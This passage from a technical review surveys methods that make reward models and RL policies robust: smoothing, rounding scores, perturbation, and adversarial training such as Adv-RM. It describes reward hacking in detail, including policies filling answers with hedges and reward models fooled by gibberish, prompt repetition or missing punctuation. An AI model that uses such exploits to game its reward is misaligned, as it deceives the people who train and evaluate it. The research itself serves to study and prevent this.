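One ablation used Walker2d data from a mediocre controller, on which SAC-10 does fail. Without the conservative term, RORL's score dropped close to SAC-10's, even with both smoothing losses. Applying the term only at recorded states also lowered the score considerably. Smoothing the Q-functions helped stabilize training, but only with the right asymmetry. With $\tau = 0.5$, which penalizes rises and falls equally, RORL did worse than with no Q-smoothing.

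Resistance to exploitation therefore seems to come mostly from conservatism and less from smoothing. The evidence is indirect, since these tests compare returns between methods and do not measure how far the Q-values exceed the true returns. Yang and colleagues also chose the strength and schedule of the conservative term separately for each dataset.

### Attacks on the observations

For the attack tests, Yang and colleagues trained with larger radii, from 0.01 to 0.07, and disturbed the observations within radii of up to 0.3. One attack adds random noise. Another searches for the observation that changes the policy's action most, and a third for the observation that leads to the action with the lowest Q-value. Both searches either pick the best of 50 random candidates or follow gradients from 20 starting points.

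The table gives returns on the mediocre Walker2d data, averaged over all radii. The last three columns show RORL with one term removed.

| Attack | EDAC, 10 networks | RORL | No conservative term | No policy smoothing | No Q-smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 95.1 | 94.1 | 68.4 | 92.8 | 92.7 |
| Action change, sampled | 68.3 | 91.0 | 62.0 | 78.7 | 91.1 |
| Action change, gradient | 37.2 | 56.9 | 37.6 | 48.6 | 57.3 |
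| Lowest Q, sampled | 62.1 | 71.0 | 35.9 | 67.1 | 62.2 |
| Lowest Q, gradient | 35.9 | 43.3 | 22.0 | 39.3 | 40.2 |
| Average | 59.7 | 71.2 | 45.2 | 65.3 | 68.7 |

RORL has no advantage over EDAC against random noise, which barely affects either. It does better under deliberate attack, and its lead grows with the radius. At the largest radius, it led EDAC by 37 points under the sampled lowest-Q attack. Averaged over all attacks, RORL scored 60.7 on Hopper against EDAC's 49.9, a gap similar to the one on Walker2d. The gap was smaller on HalfCheetah, at 43.6 against 40.0.

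Removing the conservative term lowers the average score the most, by about 26 points across all five attacks. The loss is about the same under random noise alone, so most of it probably reflects a policy that was worse to begin with. The average score therefore mixes general performance with robustness. Removing policy smoothing lowers the score by about 1 point under random noise and 12 under the sampled action-change attack, as expected of a robustness measure.

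Q-smoothing contributes least, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the ensemble. Its tiny weight may be another reason. It does help against the sampled lowest-Q attack, where removing it lowers performance by 9 points.

The strength of that attack depends on the Q-function the attacker uses. When Yang and colleagues attacked the RORL and EDAC policies using the same Q-functions, RORL's lead at the largest radius grew from 37 to 51 points. They suggest that EDAC's rougher Q-functions had protected its policy by giving the attacker poor guidance. *Towards Robust Policy* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2024) shows the same problem more clearly. An attack using CQL's own Q-function reduced CQL's Walker2d score from 55.8 to 36.7. When the attacker instead learned a better Q-function from up to 10,000 steps in the test environment, the score fell to 13.8.

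RORL takes about 30 seconds per 1,000 training steps, compared with 13 for SAC-10, 18 for EDAC and 103 for PBRL. The full three million steps take roughly 25 hours, compared with 11 for SAC-10. Replacing random sampling with a gradient search for half of the perturbations raised the time to 73 seconds per 1,000 steps and gave very similar results. Q-smoothing is the slowest and least useful of the three added terms, and Yang and colleagues suggest dropping it when computing time is limited.

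### Smoothing in other algorithms

Adding the smoothing losses to other algorithms gave mixed results. The losses made CQL considerably more robust to observation attacks, but they helped IQL only slightly on two robots and hardly at all on HalfCheetah. With EDAC on Walker2d, they helped a little at radii above 0.2 but lowered the overall score under attack. EDAC has its own form of conservatism, so this result suggests that some kinds of conservatism don't combine well with smoothing.

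In AntMaze, where a four-legged robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal, adding both smoothing losses to IQL raised its average score from 63.0 to 64.0. RORL itself scored 65.1 there without any Q-smoothing.

Nguyen and colleagues tested Q-smoothing and policy smoothing separately on TD3+BC, with no ensemble and no uncertainty penalty. The ordinary policy scored 0.87 without attacks and averaged 0.53 under attack. Q-smoothing raised the average under attack to 0.55, and policy smoothing raised it to 0.57. Q-smoothing did not help on expert data or on data from a policy still in training. With accurate observations, the score on the data from the policy still in training went from 32.5 to 32.1, so there was also no sign that Q-smoothing reduced exploitation.

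### Later comparisons

RORL's gains have only partial independent support. *SALE-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Q-Networks* (Zheng, 2025) lists RORL's scores among the best on the standard datasets, but they are the same numbers Yang and colleagues published. Zheng also notes that RORL needs substantial tuning.

In *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on nine of the datasets, first in the ordinary simulator and then with random noise equal to 5% of each change in the robot's state. This noise alters the robot's motion rather than falsifying its observations.

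| | Ordinary simulator | With noise | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 80.4 | 77.5 | 3.6% |
| EDAC | 93.0 | 68.3 | 26.6% |
| RORL | 89.5 | 78.7 | 12.1% |

RORL kept its advantage over EDAC under noise but not in the ordinary simulator. On the same nine datasets, Yang and colleagues' published scores average 96.8 for RORL and 93.5 for EDAC. One dataset greatly lowered RORL's average under noise. RORL scored 24.9 on Hopper data from a mixture of expert and mediocre controllers, and averaged 85.4 on the other eight datasets. CQL's score fell the least under noise, although its lack of smoothness in the state originally motivated RORL. Sensitivity to worst-case observations evidently does not predict sensitivity to random disturbances of the motion.

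Some later work treats false observations as a separate problem. *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) uses a diffusion model to estimate the true state from a disturbed observation before the policy acts. This can make a policy more robust, but it cannot prevent exploitation because it leaves the Q-function's training unchanged. Yang and Xu criticize smoothed policies as too conservative and too sensitive to the scale of the noise. Their own method is also sensitive to noise scale, because users must set its diffusion steps by hand for each scale and type of noise, according to *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025).

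## Smooth reward models for text

A language model writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and no token lies halfway between two others. Limiting the slope of a reward model therefore requires choosing a way to measure distance between texts. The limit helps only if texts that are close by that measure are about equally good.

### What counts as a small change

Edit distance is the number of words you must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Adding "not" to "These mushrooms are safe to eat" is a one-word edit that can turn a dangerous answer into a good one. If the true reward rises from −1 to 1, its Lipschitz constant $L^*$ is at least 2 points per word. For a reward model with the same constant, the error bound ten words from the nearest training example is at least 40 points, which is too loose to be useful. Tightening the cap on the model's constant also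 does harm, because a cap of 0.1 points per word forces the model to score the two mushroom answers within 0.1 points of each other. Reward models already have trouble with such similar texts. *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) tested them on sets of similar instructions and found them far less accurate than people.

One can instead use a separate network to turn each text into a vector, called an embedding, and measure the distance between vectors. Embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about, so an answer and its negation can still lie close together. Another option is to add noise to the vectors that represent tokens inside the reward model. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise has no clear meaning for the tokens themselves. A token vector with noise added usually matches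 no token, so part of the smoothing would apply to inputs that no policy can produce.

Theoretical work often avoids the difficulty by assuming smoothness. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) treats a language model's logits, the raw numbers used to choose each token, as its output and assumes that the reward is Lipschitz in them. But readers judge the chosen words, and a tiny change in the logits can change the chosen word from "safe" to "unsafe".

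Paraphrase is a more relevant criterion because it depends on whether two texts mean the same thing, but it isn't a distance. It identifies pairs that should score alike without limiting how fast the score may change between other texts. Requiring paraphrases to score alike is also a mistake when the wording is part of the task, as in a poem or an answer with a required format, because they can then deserve different scores. Automatic paraphrasers also make mistakes. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had two people check 210 machine-written paraphrases of instructions to robots. For 25 of the paraphrases, at least one checker found a change of meaning.

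*Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) encourages adjacent parts of a single response to have more similar rewards when the language model was more likely to continue from one to the next. The value of an unfinished response is the average value of its possible continuations, weighted by probability. If the next word has a probability of 0.95 and all values lie between 0 and 1, adding that word changes the value by at most 0.05. An unexpected "not" has a low probability, so it can still change the score a lot. The drawback is that the method doesn't constrain how the rewards of two separate responses compare.

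### Training on paraphrases

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga et al., 2025) measures how much reward models depend on wording. It starts from RewardBench, a standard test in which a reward model has to score the better of two responses higher, and alters the inputs in 28 ways that should not change the ranking. Some follow a template, such as ten quotation marks on either side of each text. Others imitate everyday noise with typing errors, paraphrases, or conversion to speech and back. A few target one subject, for example by renaming the variables in a program.

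The ten leading reward models tested consistently lost accuracy when the text was altered, and some scored below chance under the more adversarial alterations. In the mathematics problems, the correct solutions always gave the final answer in a box, while the wrong ones gave it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so part of the original score came from recognizing the format.

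Some alterations can change the meaning of a text, such as deleting a random word, which could be "not". For this alteration and two others, Wu and colleagues required the embeddings of the old and new text to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, but they acknowledge that this does not guarantee the same meaning. They therefore looked mainly at rankings, because an alteration that damages both responses equally should not change which is better.

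They then trained a reward model of their own to give paraphrases similar scores. With $v$ for the human rating of response $y$, and $\tilde y$ for a paraphrase written by the language model Llama 3 70B, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_\theta(x,y)-v\big)^2+\alpha\big(r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,\tilde y)\big)^2\Big]$$

with $\alpha = 10$. A linear model shows how this differs from a gradient penalty. If $r = w^\top h$, where $h$ is a vector of features of the text, the second term equals $\alpha\,w^\top C w$, with $C = \mathbb{E}[(h-\tilde h)(h-\tilde h)^\top]$. A gradient penalty would put the identity matrix in place of $C$ and shrink every weight alike. The paraphrase term shrinks only the weights on features that paraphrasing changes. A feature that captures whether the answer is correct costs nothing, while a quirk of wording with weight 1 that typically shifts by 0.5 costs $10 \times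 0.25 = 2.5$. A preference for long answers probably survives, because a paraphrase tends to be about as long as the original.

The table gives ranking accuracy in percent before and after the alterations:

| RewardBench subset | Standard, original | Standard, altered | Paraphrase term, original | Paraphrase term, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
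| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

Altering the inputs reduced the new model's accuracy by less than the old model's in all four subsets, but partly because the new model was less accurate on the original inputs. On Safety, this explains the whole change, since the new model was also less accurate on altered inputs. On the other three subsets, it was 3 to 4 points more accurate on altered inputs. It also beat a control model trained on the same paraphrases as extra labelled examples, so the gain did not come from the additional text alone.

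The benefit carried over to alterations not seen in training. On Chat Hard, the loss under unfamiliar alterations fell from 17.1 points to 8.9. Oddly, the loss under paraphrasing itself barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4, and on Reasoning it rose slightly.

To see whether this helps an optimizer, Wu and colleagues drew 64 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. They also fine-tuned a language model on responses chosen this way. In every setting, responses selected with the new reward model beat those selected with the standard one, winning up to 59% of comparisons. A shrunken reward cannot explain the result, because both tests use best-of-64 sampling, which depends only on how the rewards rank the responses. However, the judge, Llama 3 70B, had also written the training paraphrases and might share any preferences they reflect. The tests also did not go far enough to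 show whether true quality would eventually peak and fall, as it did in the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

The same fragility appears in vision-language models, which some robotics researchers use to score a video of a robot against a written goal. Jeung and colleagues kept each video fixed and reworded the goal, using 21,673 paraphrases that passed a strict check that the meaning was unchanged. When the rewording switched between describing an action and describing its result, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rated the same video both a failure and a success in 61% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 16%. The two models had the same average error, about one point on a five-point scale. Yet choosing the best of 20 videos by Gemini's scores lost 1.33 points of true progress, barely better than the 1.40 lost by choosing at random, while choosing by Claude's scores lost 0.58. Larger models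 in the Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 families tended to be less consistent than smaller ones.

Jeung and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a penalty on the variance of its scores across paraphrases. Training reduced contradictory ratings from 20.0% of videos to 5.7%, but it also taught the model to predict human ratings of progress, which the original model had never done. RoboReward-4B, an earlier reward model of the same size trained on such ratings, reached 8.6%, so the ratings probably account for most of the improvement. No policy was trained against any of these models.

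A policy controls the robot's behaviour but not the wording of its goal, so consistency across goals is closer to smoothness in the state than to smoothness in the action. Exploitation depends on how the score varies with what the policy can change. In the text experiments, Wu and colleagues paraphrased only the responses because paraphrasing prompts had worked less well in early trials. Gao, Xu and colleagues similarly found that penalizing the state gradient worked less well.

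### Smoothing inside the network

No published experiment appears to have trained a language reward model with a Lipschitz cap, a gradient penalty or noise on its token vectors and then optimized a policy against it. Ackermann and colleagues regularize the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters in RLHF. The closest work on the reward model itself concerns its hidden states, the vectors the network computes before producing a score.

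An early example is Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. A reward model usually starts as a language model whose output layer gives way to a new, randomly initialized one. Training that new layer can distort the features that the language model had learned. Their model, GRM, keeps the old output layer alongside the new one and trains both on the same hidden states:

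$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

The simplest and most stable version of $L_{\text{text}}$ trains the network to assign a high probability to the preferred responses. Yang and colleagues derive the term from a game in which the reward model is trained against a policy optimized for high scores, but the final method does not generate any adversarial responses.

With 40,000 training comparisons, GRM raised accuracy on an unfamiliar test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 70.3% to 78.7%. In a gold-reward test with 7-billion-parameter reward models, best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 405 responses gained about 1.5 points of gold reward with GRM and 0.5 with an ordinary reward model. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward fell early with the ordinary models and kept rising with GRM. These large gains are evidence for preserving good features, but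 nothing in GRM's loss limits how fast the score changes between neighbouring hidden states. In later work, Miao and colleagues regularized the policy in a compressed version of the hidden states, which also doesn't constrain the reward model's slope.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, came closer by perturbing the weights of the reward model's last layer. That layer computes $r = w^\top h + b$ from the final hidden state $h$. Their training algorithm draws several responses to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The difference from the average, $A_j$, is the advantage of response $j$. With $\bar h$ for the average hidden state of the group, the smallest change to $w$ that could reverse the sign of $A_j$ has length

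$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j-\bar h\|}$$

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by $1-\epsilon/\Delta_j$. For example, if two responses have hidden states 4 units from the average and advantages of 2 and 0.4, their radii $\Delta_j$ are 0.5 and 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the first keeps 60% of its advantage, while the second's advantage changes from 0.4 to $-0.4$. Such reversals are common because $\epsilon$ is set from the data so that a chosen share of the radii in each batch fall below it, 40% in one experiment.

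Since $A_j = w^\top(h_j-\bar h)$, the radius $\Delta_j$ is a slope, the change in score per unit of distance between hidden states. SignCert-PO gives more weight to responses with a high slope, not a low one. It discounts a small difference in score between responses that the network represents very differently.

On a summarization task with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the gold model rated 60.0% of summaries above human-written ones with SignCert-PO, compared with 21.0% with ordinary training. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, SignCert-PO made no difference on summarization (66.0% against 66.9%). On AlpacaFarm, a test of general instruction following, ordinary training lowered the same Qwen model's win rate from 37.8% to 26.9%, while SignCert-PO raised it to 48.6%. With Pythia, the gold reward under ordinary training peaked below SignCert-PO's final level, so early stopping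 alone does not explain the improvement. But when Ono and colleagues cut the KL weight to 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with both methods.

They also added noise to the reward model's token embeddings and recorded how often each advantage kept its sign. Responses with a larger $\Delta_j$ kept it more often, with a rank correlation of 0.67. So in this one model, robustness to embedding noise correlates with a quantity that helps against reward hacking, but nobody has yet used that noise to train the reward model.

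### Rounding the scores

If small differences in score are unreliable, a simpler remedy is to erase them. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue that many responses to a prompt are equally good, and that a policy can learn to exploit whatever makes a reward model prefer one of them. They judge a reward model by two probabilities. Let $u$ be the true quality of a response, which takes whole-number values, and let $\epsilon$ be a tolerance below which two scores count as tied:

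$$D(\epsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b)+\epsilon \mid u(a)>u(b)\big), \qquad S(\epsilon) = P\big(|r(a)-r(b)|\le\epsilon \mid u(a)=u(b)\big)$$

$D$ is discriminative ability, the probability that the reward model scores a better response clearly higher. $S$ is specificity, the probability that it treats equally good responses as equal. Standard benchmarks mostly measure $D$.

One example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". The reward model Skywork V1 scores Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, at −1.3. It scores Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3, below Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year and scores −18.8. With a tolerance of 3, the model's discriminative ability on this prompt is 83.3%, but its specificity is only 25%.

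To decide which scores to merge, Viswanathan and colleagues run the reward model four times on each response with dropout, which switches off a random 2% of the network's units. The spread of the results gives a standard deviation $\hat\sigma_i$ for each score $\hat\mu_i$. Treating the scores as independent and normally distributed, with $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution and $m = \hat\mu_i-\hat\mu_j$, they calculate

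$$P(|r_i-r_j|<\delta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta-m}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_i^2+\hat\sigma_j^2}}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\delta-m}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma_i^2+\hat\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

Responses share a cluster only if this probability exceeds a threshold for every pair in the cluster. Each response's reward is its cluster's rank.

For Skywork, $\delta = 10$ and the threshold is 0.8. If every score has a standard deviation of 2, Djokovic and the women's doubles winners, at −1.7 and −8.2, form one cluster, which removes a false difference of almost 7 points. But the men's doubles winners, at −15.4 and −19.3, are in the same cluster as the two wrong answers. The theory behind the method rules this out by assuming that errors are always smaller than half the gap between adjacent quality levels, but Skywork's scores for Farah and Sock violate that assumption. When the assumption holds and errors are uniformly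 distributed, the average of $D$ and $S$ can't exceed 5/6 for the raw scores at any tolerance, while a well-placed threshold reaches 1.

The same trade-off appears on a larger set of prompts with several correct answers. Clustering raised GRM's specificity from 41.4% to 78.5% but lowered its discriminative ability from 97.0% to 82.6%. The changes were smaller for Skywork V1, whose specificity rose from 42.4% to 52.5% and whose discriminative ability fell from 99.2% to 97.4%.

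Rounding is in one sense the opposite of a Lipschitz limit, because it makes the reward jump at each threshold. Two responses with almost identical raw scores can receive rewards a full point apart if they fall on either side of one. Between thresholds, however, the reward is flat, so a policy gains nothing by adding a flourish that doesn't push the score past the next threshold.

Exact ties matter because GRPO, a common training algorithm and the one used in these experiments, normally divides the score differences within a group of responses by their standard deviation. A group whose scores run from 5.00 to 5.01 therefore gives the policy as strong a training signal as one whose scores run from 0 to 10. A smoothness penalty that makes all the differences a hundred times smaller doesn't weaken this signal, but tied scores remove it.

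A smoother alternative, used in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), is to pass the score through a logistic curve. With the curve centred on 3, scores of 0.9 and 1 end up 0.01 apart, while 1 and 5 end up 0.76 apart. With this transformation, adding random noise to the scores hardly changed the quality of the selected responses. However, this noise is different for every response, so a policy cannot learn to exploit it as it can a consistent preference.

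Viswanathan and colleagues tested a consistent bias by training a reward model on comparisons of which 80% favoured correctly following an instruction and 20% favoured hedging words such as "possibly". Policies trained on the model's raw scores improved at first, then filled their answers with hedges and did worse at the task. Rounding the scores reduced the hedging and preserved task performance. Clipping extreme scores worked when 10% of the comparisons favoured hedging but failed badly at 20%.

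In a more realistic test, they trained Llama 3.1 8B against four public reward models at two KL weights and measured its accuracy on three benchmarks. Rounding was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, and by their criterion significantly worse in none. The results on MATH, a set of competition problems on which the untrained policy scored 47.2%, show why that summary needs some care:

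| Reward model | KL weight 0.01, raw | KL weight 0.01, rounded | KL weight 0.05, raw | KL weight 0.05, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

The 33.4 includes a run in which the policy answered the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question. With three runs per setting, that one failure makes the standard deviation too large for the drop to count as significant. Rounding helped most in the three cases where the raw scores had damaged the policy (GRM and ArmoRM at the low KL weight, ArmoRM at the high one), but the policy still ended below its starting point in all three. Rounding mostly limited the damage, and it increased training time by about 15%.

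### Image reward models

Images are lists of numbers, so the methods that lack a clear meaning for text apply to them directly. Image reward models are also more exposed to exploitation, because some training methods pass the reward model's gradient directly to the image generator. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that generators exploited a wide range of rewards by producing unrealistic images full of artifacts. It also cites an earlier hypothesis that direct access to the gradient makes this worse.

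Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, tested smoothing on this problem without retraining the reward model. For each generated image $x$, they use the lowest score within a small distance $\rho$ instead of the score itself. To first order,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} r(x+\delta) \;\approx\; r(x)-\rho\,\|\nabla_x r(x)\|$$

so an image loses reward in proportion to the slope at that point. With $\rho = 0.01$, an image that scores 1 where the slope is 5 keeps 0.95, and one that scores 1 where the slope is 50 keeps 0.5. A second version perturbs the generator's parameters instead of the image.

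They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 against the reward model HPSv2 and evaluated the images with two others, PickScore and ImageReward. These are the ImageReward scores for two training methods:

| | AlignProp | DRTune |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.032 | 0.842 |
| Perturbed image | 0.453 | 0.878 |
| Perturbed generator parameters | 0.511 | 0.853 |
| Both | 0.528 | 0.903 |

Perturbing the image alone helped in both cases, which is the most direct evidence that limiting input sensitivity improves training against a reward model. However, with DRTune, either perturbation by itself slightly lowered PickScore, from 21.91 to 21.83. The evaluators are also learned reward models and may share HPSv2's mistakes. A study with 17 human raters supported the method, but Kim and Sim consider it too small to be conclusive.

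It is less certain that the gains come from reduced exploitation. The HPSv2 score rose along with the other scores, from 24.93 to 32.02 with AlignProp, but it should have fallen if flattening only removed false rewards. Better gradients may have made the optimization more effective, as they may have for Moore and colleagues' legged robots. Kim and Sim also report a correlation of −0.80 between the steepness of the reward landscape and PickScore during training, but two quantities that both drift as training proceeds can correlate even if neither causes the other.

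*GARDO* (2025) addresses the same problem by regularizing only the images whose scores look spurious, on the grounds that a penalty on every image also slows real improvement. It leaves the reward's slope unchanged. This difference may matter when the reward model has learned a broad but wrong trend. If its score rises steadily with colour saturation, for example, Kim and Sim's correction subtracts the same amount from every image, and the generator keeps making them more saturated.

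## Training reward models on responses found by an adversary

Labelled examples of oversaturated images can correct a reward model's steady preference for saturated colours, while limiting the model's slope does not. Adversarial training searches for mistakes to correct with labelled examples, but having people check everything it finds would take too much time and money.

### How Adv-RM works

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, replace the human check with a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a language model, the adversary, to write responses that the target model $R_1$ scores highly and the second model $R_2$ scores low. After rescaling both models' scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they give the adversary the reward

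$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that $R_1$ gives to the original policy's responses to prompt $x$, and the constant $C$ is large enough that the second case is always worse. The weight $\lambda$ is between 8 and 12. With $\lambda = 10$, a response that scores 1 and −2 earns 21, while one that scores 3 and −1 earns 13. Once a response clears the threshold, the adversary gains far more by lowering the second score than by raising the first. Without this uneven weighting, the adversary could settle on responses that both models score highly, one higher than the other. In an ablation, equal weights cut its success rate from 93% to 16%.

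A filter keeps the responses that clear the threshold and whose value of $R_1 - \lambda R_2$ is at least 1.96 standard deviations above that of ordinary responses. Each becomes the rejected response in a new comparison, and the preferred response is an ordinary one that $R_1$ scores above average. About 1,000 of these comparisons are added to the original data, and a new reward model is trained from scratch on the combined set. The search then starts again against the new model, and it stopped succeeding after two rounds. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the adversary's responses are not very diverse.

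### What the adversary found

In the gold-reward experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true scores. $R_1$ and $R_2$ were 8-billion-parameter models that had learned from the same gold labels in different orders. An attack met the strict criterion if $R_1$ scored the response above the average ordinary response while the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below. A looser criterion required only that the two models rank a pair of responses in opposite orders. These are the success rates on test prompts:

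| Attack | Looser criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 18.8% | 0% |
| Rewriting in another style | 0% | 0% |
| Training an ordinary policy for too long | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |

The synonym and style attacks had 50 attempts per prompt, while Adv-RM had only four. The overtrained policy mostly wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

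Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three large public reward models. Here success meant that the target model preferred the adversary's response and a judge preferred the other one:

| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

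Human judges found that synonym substitution succeeded in 13% to 20% of cases. Skywork gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and Nemotron-4 to text without punctuation. Attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other. The low figure from Llama 405B may mean that the same responses also fooled it as a judge. Bukharin and colleagues did not retrain any of these large models, so the results show how vulnerable the models were, but not whether adversarial training would have protected them.

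### Missing labels rather than smoothness

The responses that exploited the reward model, such as a long answer with gibberish in the middle, were far from the training data. The error bound $e + (L + L^*)d$ is loose there because the distance $d$ is large. Making the reward model smoother around ordinary responses would do little to prevent such exploitation.

The zeros in the table overstate the case, however. Swapping synonyms barely changes how good an answer is, so the gold score has little chance of falling by two standard deviations, however much $R_1$ changes. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) tested a more dangerous attack, which tries to raise the score of a bad response. The attack edited rejected responses to make a 3-billion-parameter reward model score them above the preferred ones. Swapping in words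 that a language model rated as plausible worked 99% of the time, after 49 swaps on average. Each swap is a small change, but 49 of them can produce a very different text. Lowering the reward model's slope would increase the number of swaps needed but wouldn't prevent the attack.

Adversarial training can make a learned objective steeper. In the worked example, the surrogate that extends its last line scores $x = 10$ at 3, while the true value is −15. If an adversary finds this point and someone measures it, a surrogate that joins the measurements with straight lines has to fall from 1 at $x = 2$ to −15 at $x = 10$, so its steepest slope rises from 0.75 to 2. A slope cap of 1 would prevent this correction because it lets the two scores differ by at most 8, while the measurements differ by 16. The surrogate would then be wrong by at least 4 at one or both points.

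In the error bound, the new label reduces $d$, the distance to the nearest data point, but does not limit $L$, whereas smoothing limits $L$ without changing $d$. Training for consistency across paraphrases, or on worst-case perturbations of a robot's state, spreads existing scores to nearby inputs but adds no information about distant ones. Adv-RM adds off-support labels, so it is not strictly a smoothing method. It is closer to conservatism, because the ordinary response wins every new comparison and the reward model may partly learn that unusual text is bad.

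### Is a disputed response a bad one?

Nobody reads the 1,000 added responses, so their labels depend on the assumption that an unusual response is bad if the models disagree on it. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption against the gold reward. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the adversary's responses.

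The second figure supports a narrower claim than the assumption. $R_1$ gave both groups similar scores, so strong disagreement among the adversary's responses mostly meant a very low score from $R_2$, which was trained on the same gold labels. The experiment therefore shows that a second model is usually right when it gives strange text a very low score. Disagreement about ordinary text is not very informative, so subtracting it from the reward throughout training may mainly add noise. Even very low scores are sometimes wrong. On the two Nemotron models, people did not confirm about a fifth of the attacks, and those responses would have entered the training data with a wrong or doubtful label.

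The search also misses any response that both models overrate. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much this can hide. Let each of $J$ reward models make a shared error $c$ plus an independent error $u_j$ of its own. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u_j)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u_j)$$

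where disagreement is the variance of the scores across models. Take two models whose shared error has variance 1 and whose individual errors have variance 0.1. Their average has an error variance of 1.05, but their disagreement is only 0.05. With no shared error and individual errors of variance 1, the disagreement is ten times as large and the error variance less than half. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone cannot reveal the shared error. If every model overrates long answers by two points, the scores are exactly what they would be if long answers really were two points better. Detecting the difference takes outside evidence, such as human judgments or answers that a program can check.

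Reward models often share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that averaging several reward models reduces reward hacking, especially if the models had different pretraining, but that policies still exploit the mistakes all of them make. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a panel of four models was equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The two models in the gold-reward experiment differed only in the order of their training data, so they probably shared most of the errors they learned from it. Adv-RM is therefore better suited to finding gibberish than to finding a broad but wrong trend that the comparisons themselves suggest.

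### Training policies against the repaired models

In the reinforcement learning stage of the gold-reward experiment, the policy trained with the ordinary reward model performed best after about 50 steps. With the Adv-RM model, the gold reward peaked only slightly higher, but training could continue with minimal reward hacking. The policy's answers also grew only slightly longer, so the added examples may correct more than the oddities the adversary found.

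In a second experiment, Bukharin and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on human preferences and used other models to evaluate the resulting policies. The policy trained with an ordinary reward model peaked after about 80 steps. The policy trained with Adv-RM stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as the ordinary one. Adv-RM also made training more stable than did the average of several reward models, that average minus their disagreement, or RRM, a simpler method that uses answers to other prompts as rejected examples. RRM came closest to Adv-RM, and the two can be combined.

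Adv-RM therefore helps mainly when training continues past the ordinary run's peak. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would sacrifice little quality, but finding the peak requires a trustworthy judge. Comparing policies at equal KL distance would also be a stronger test than counting steps, since a policy that learns more slowly takes more steps to degrade. Adv-RM's slightly higher peak is some evidence that slower learning doesn't fully explain the benefit. Two rounds of Adv-RM tripled the computation, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

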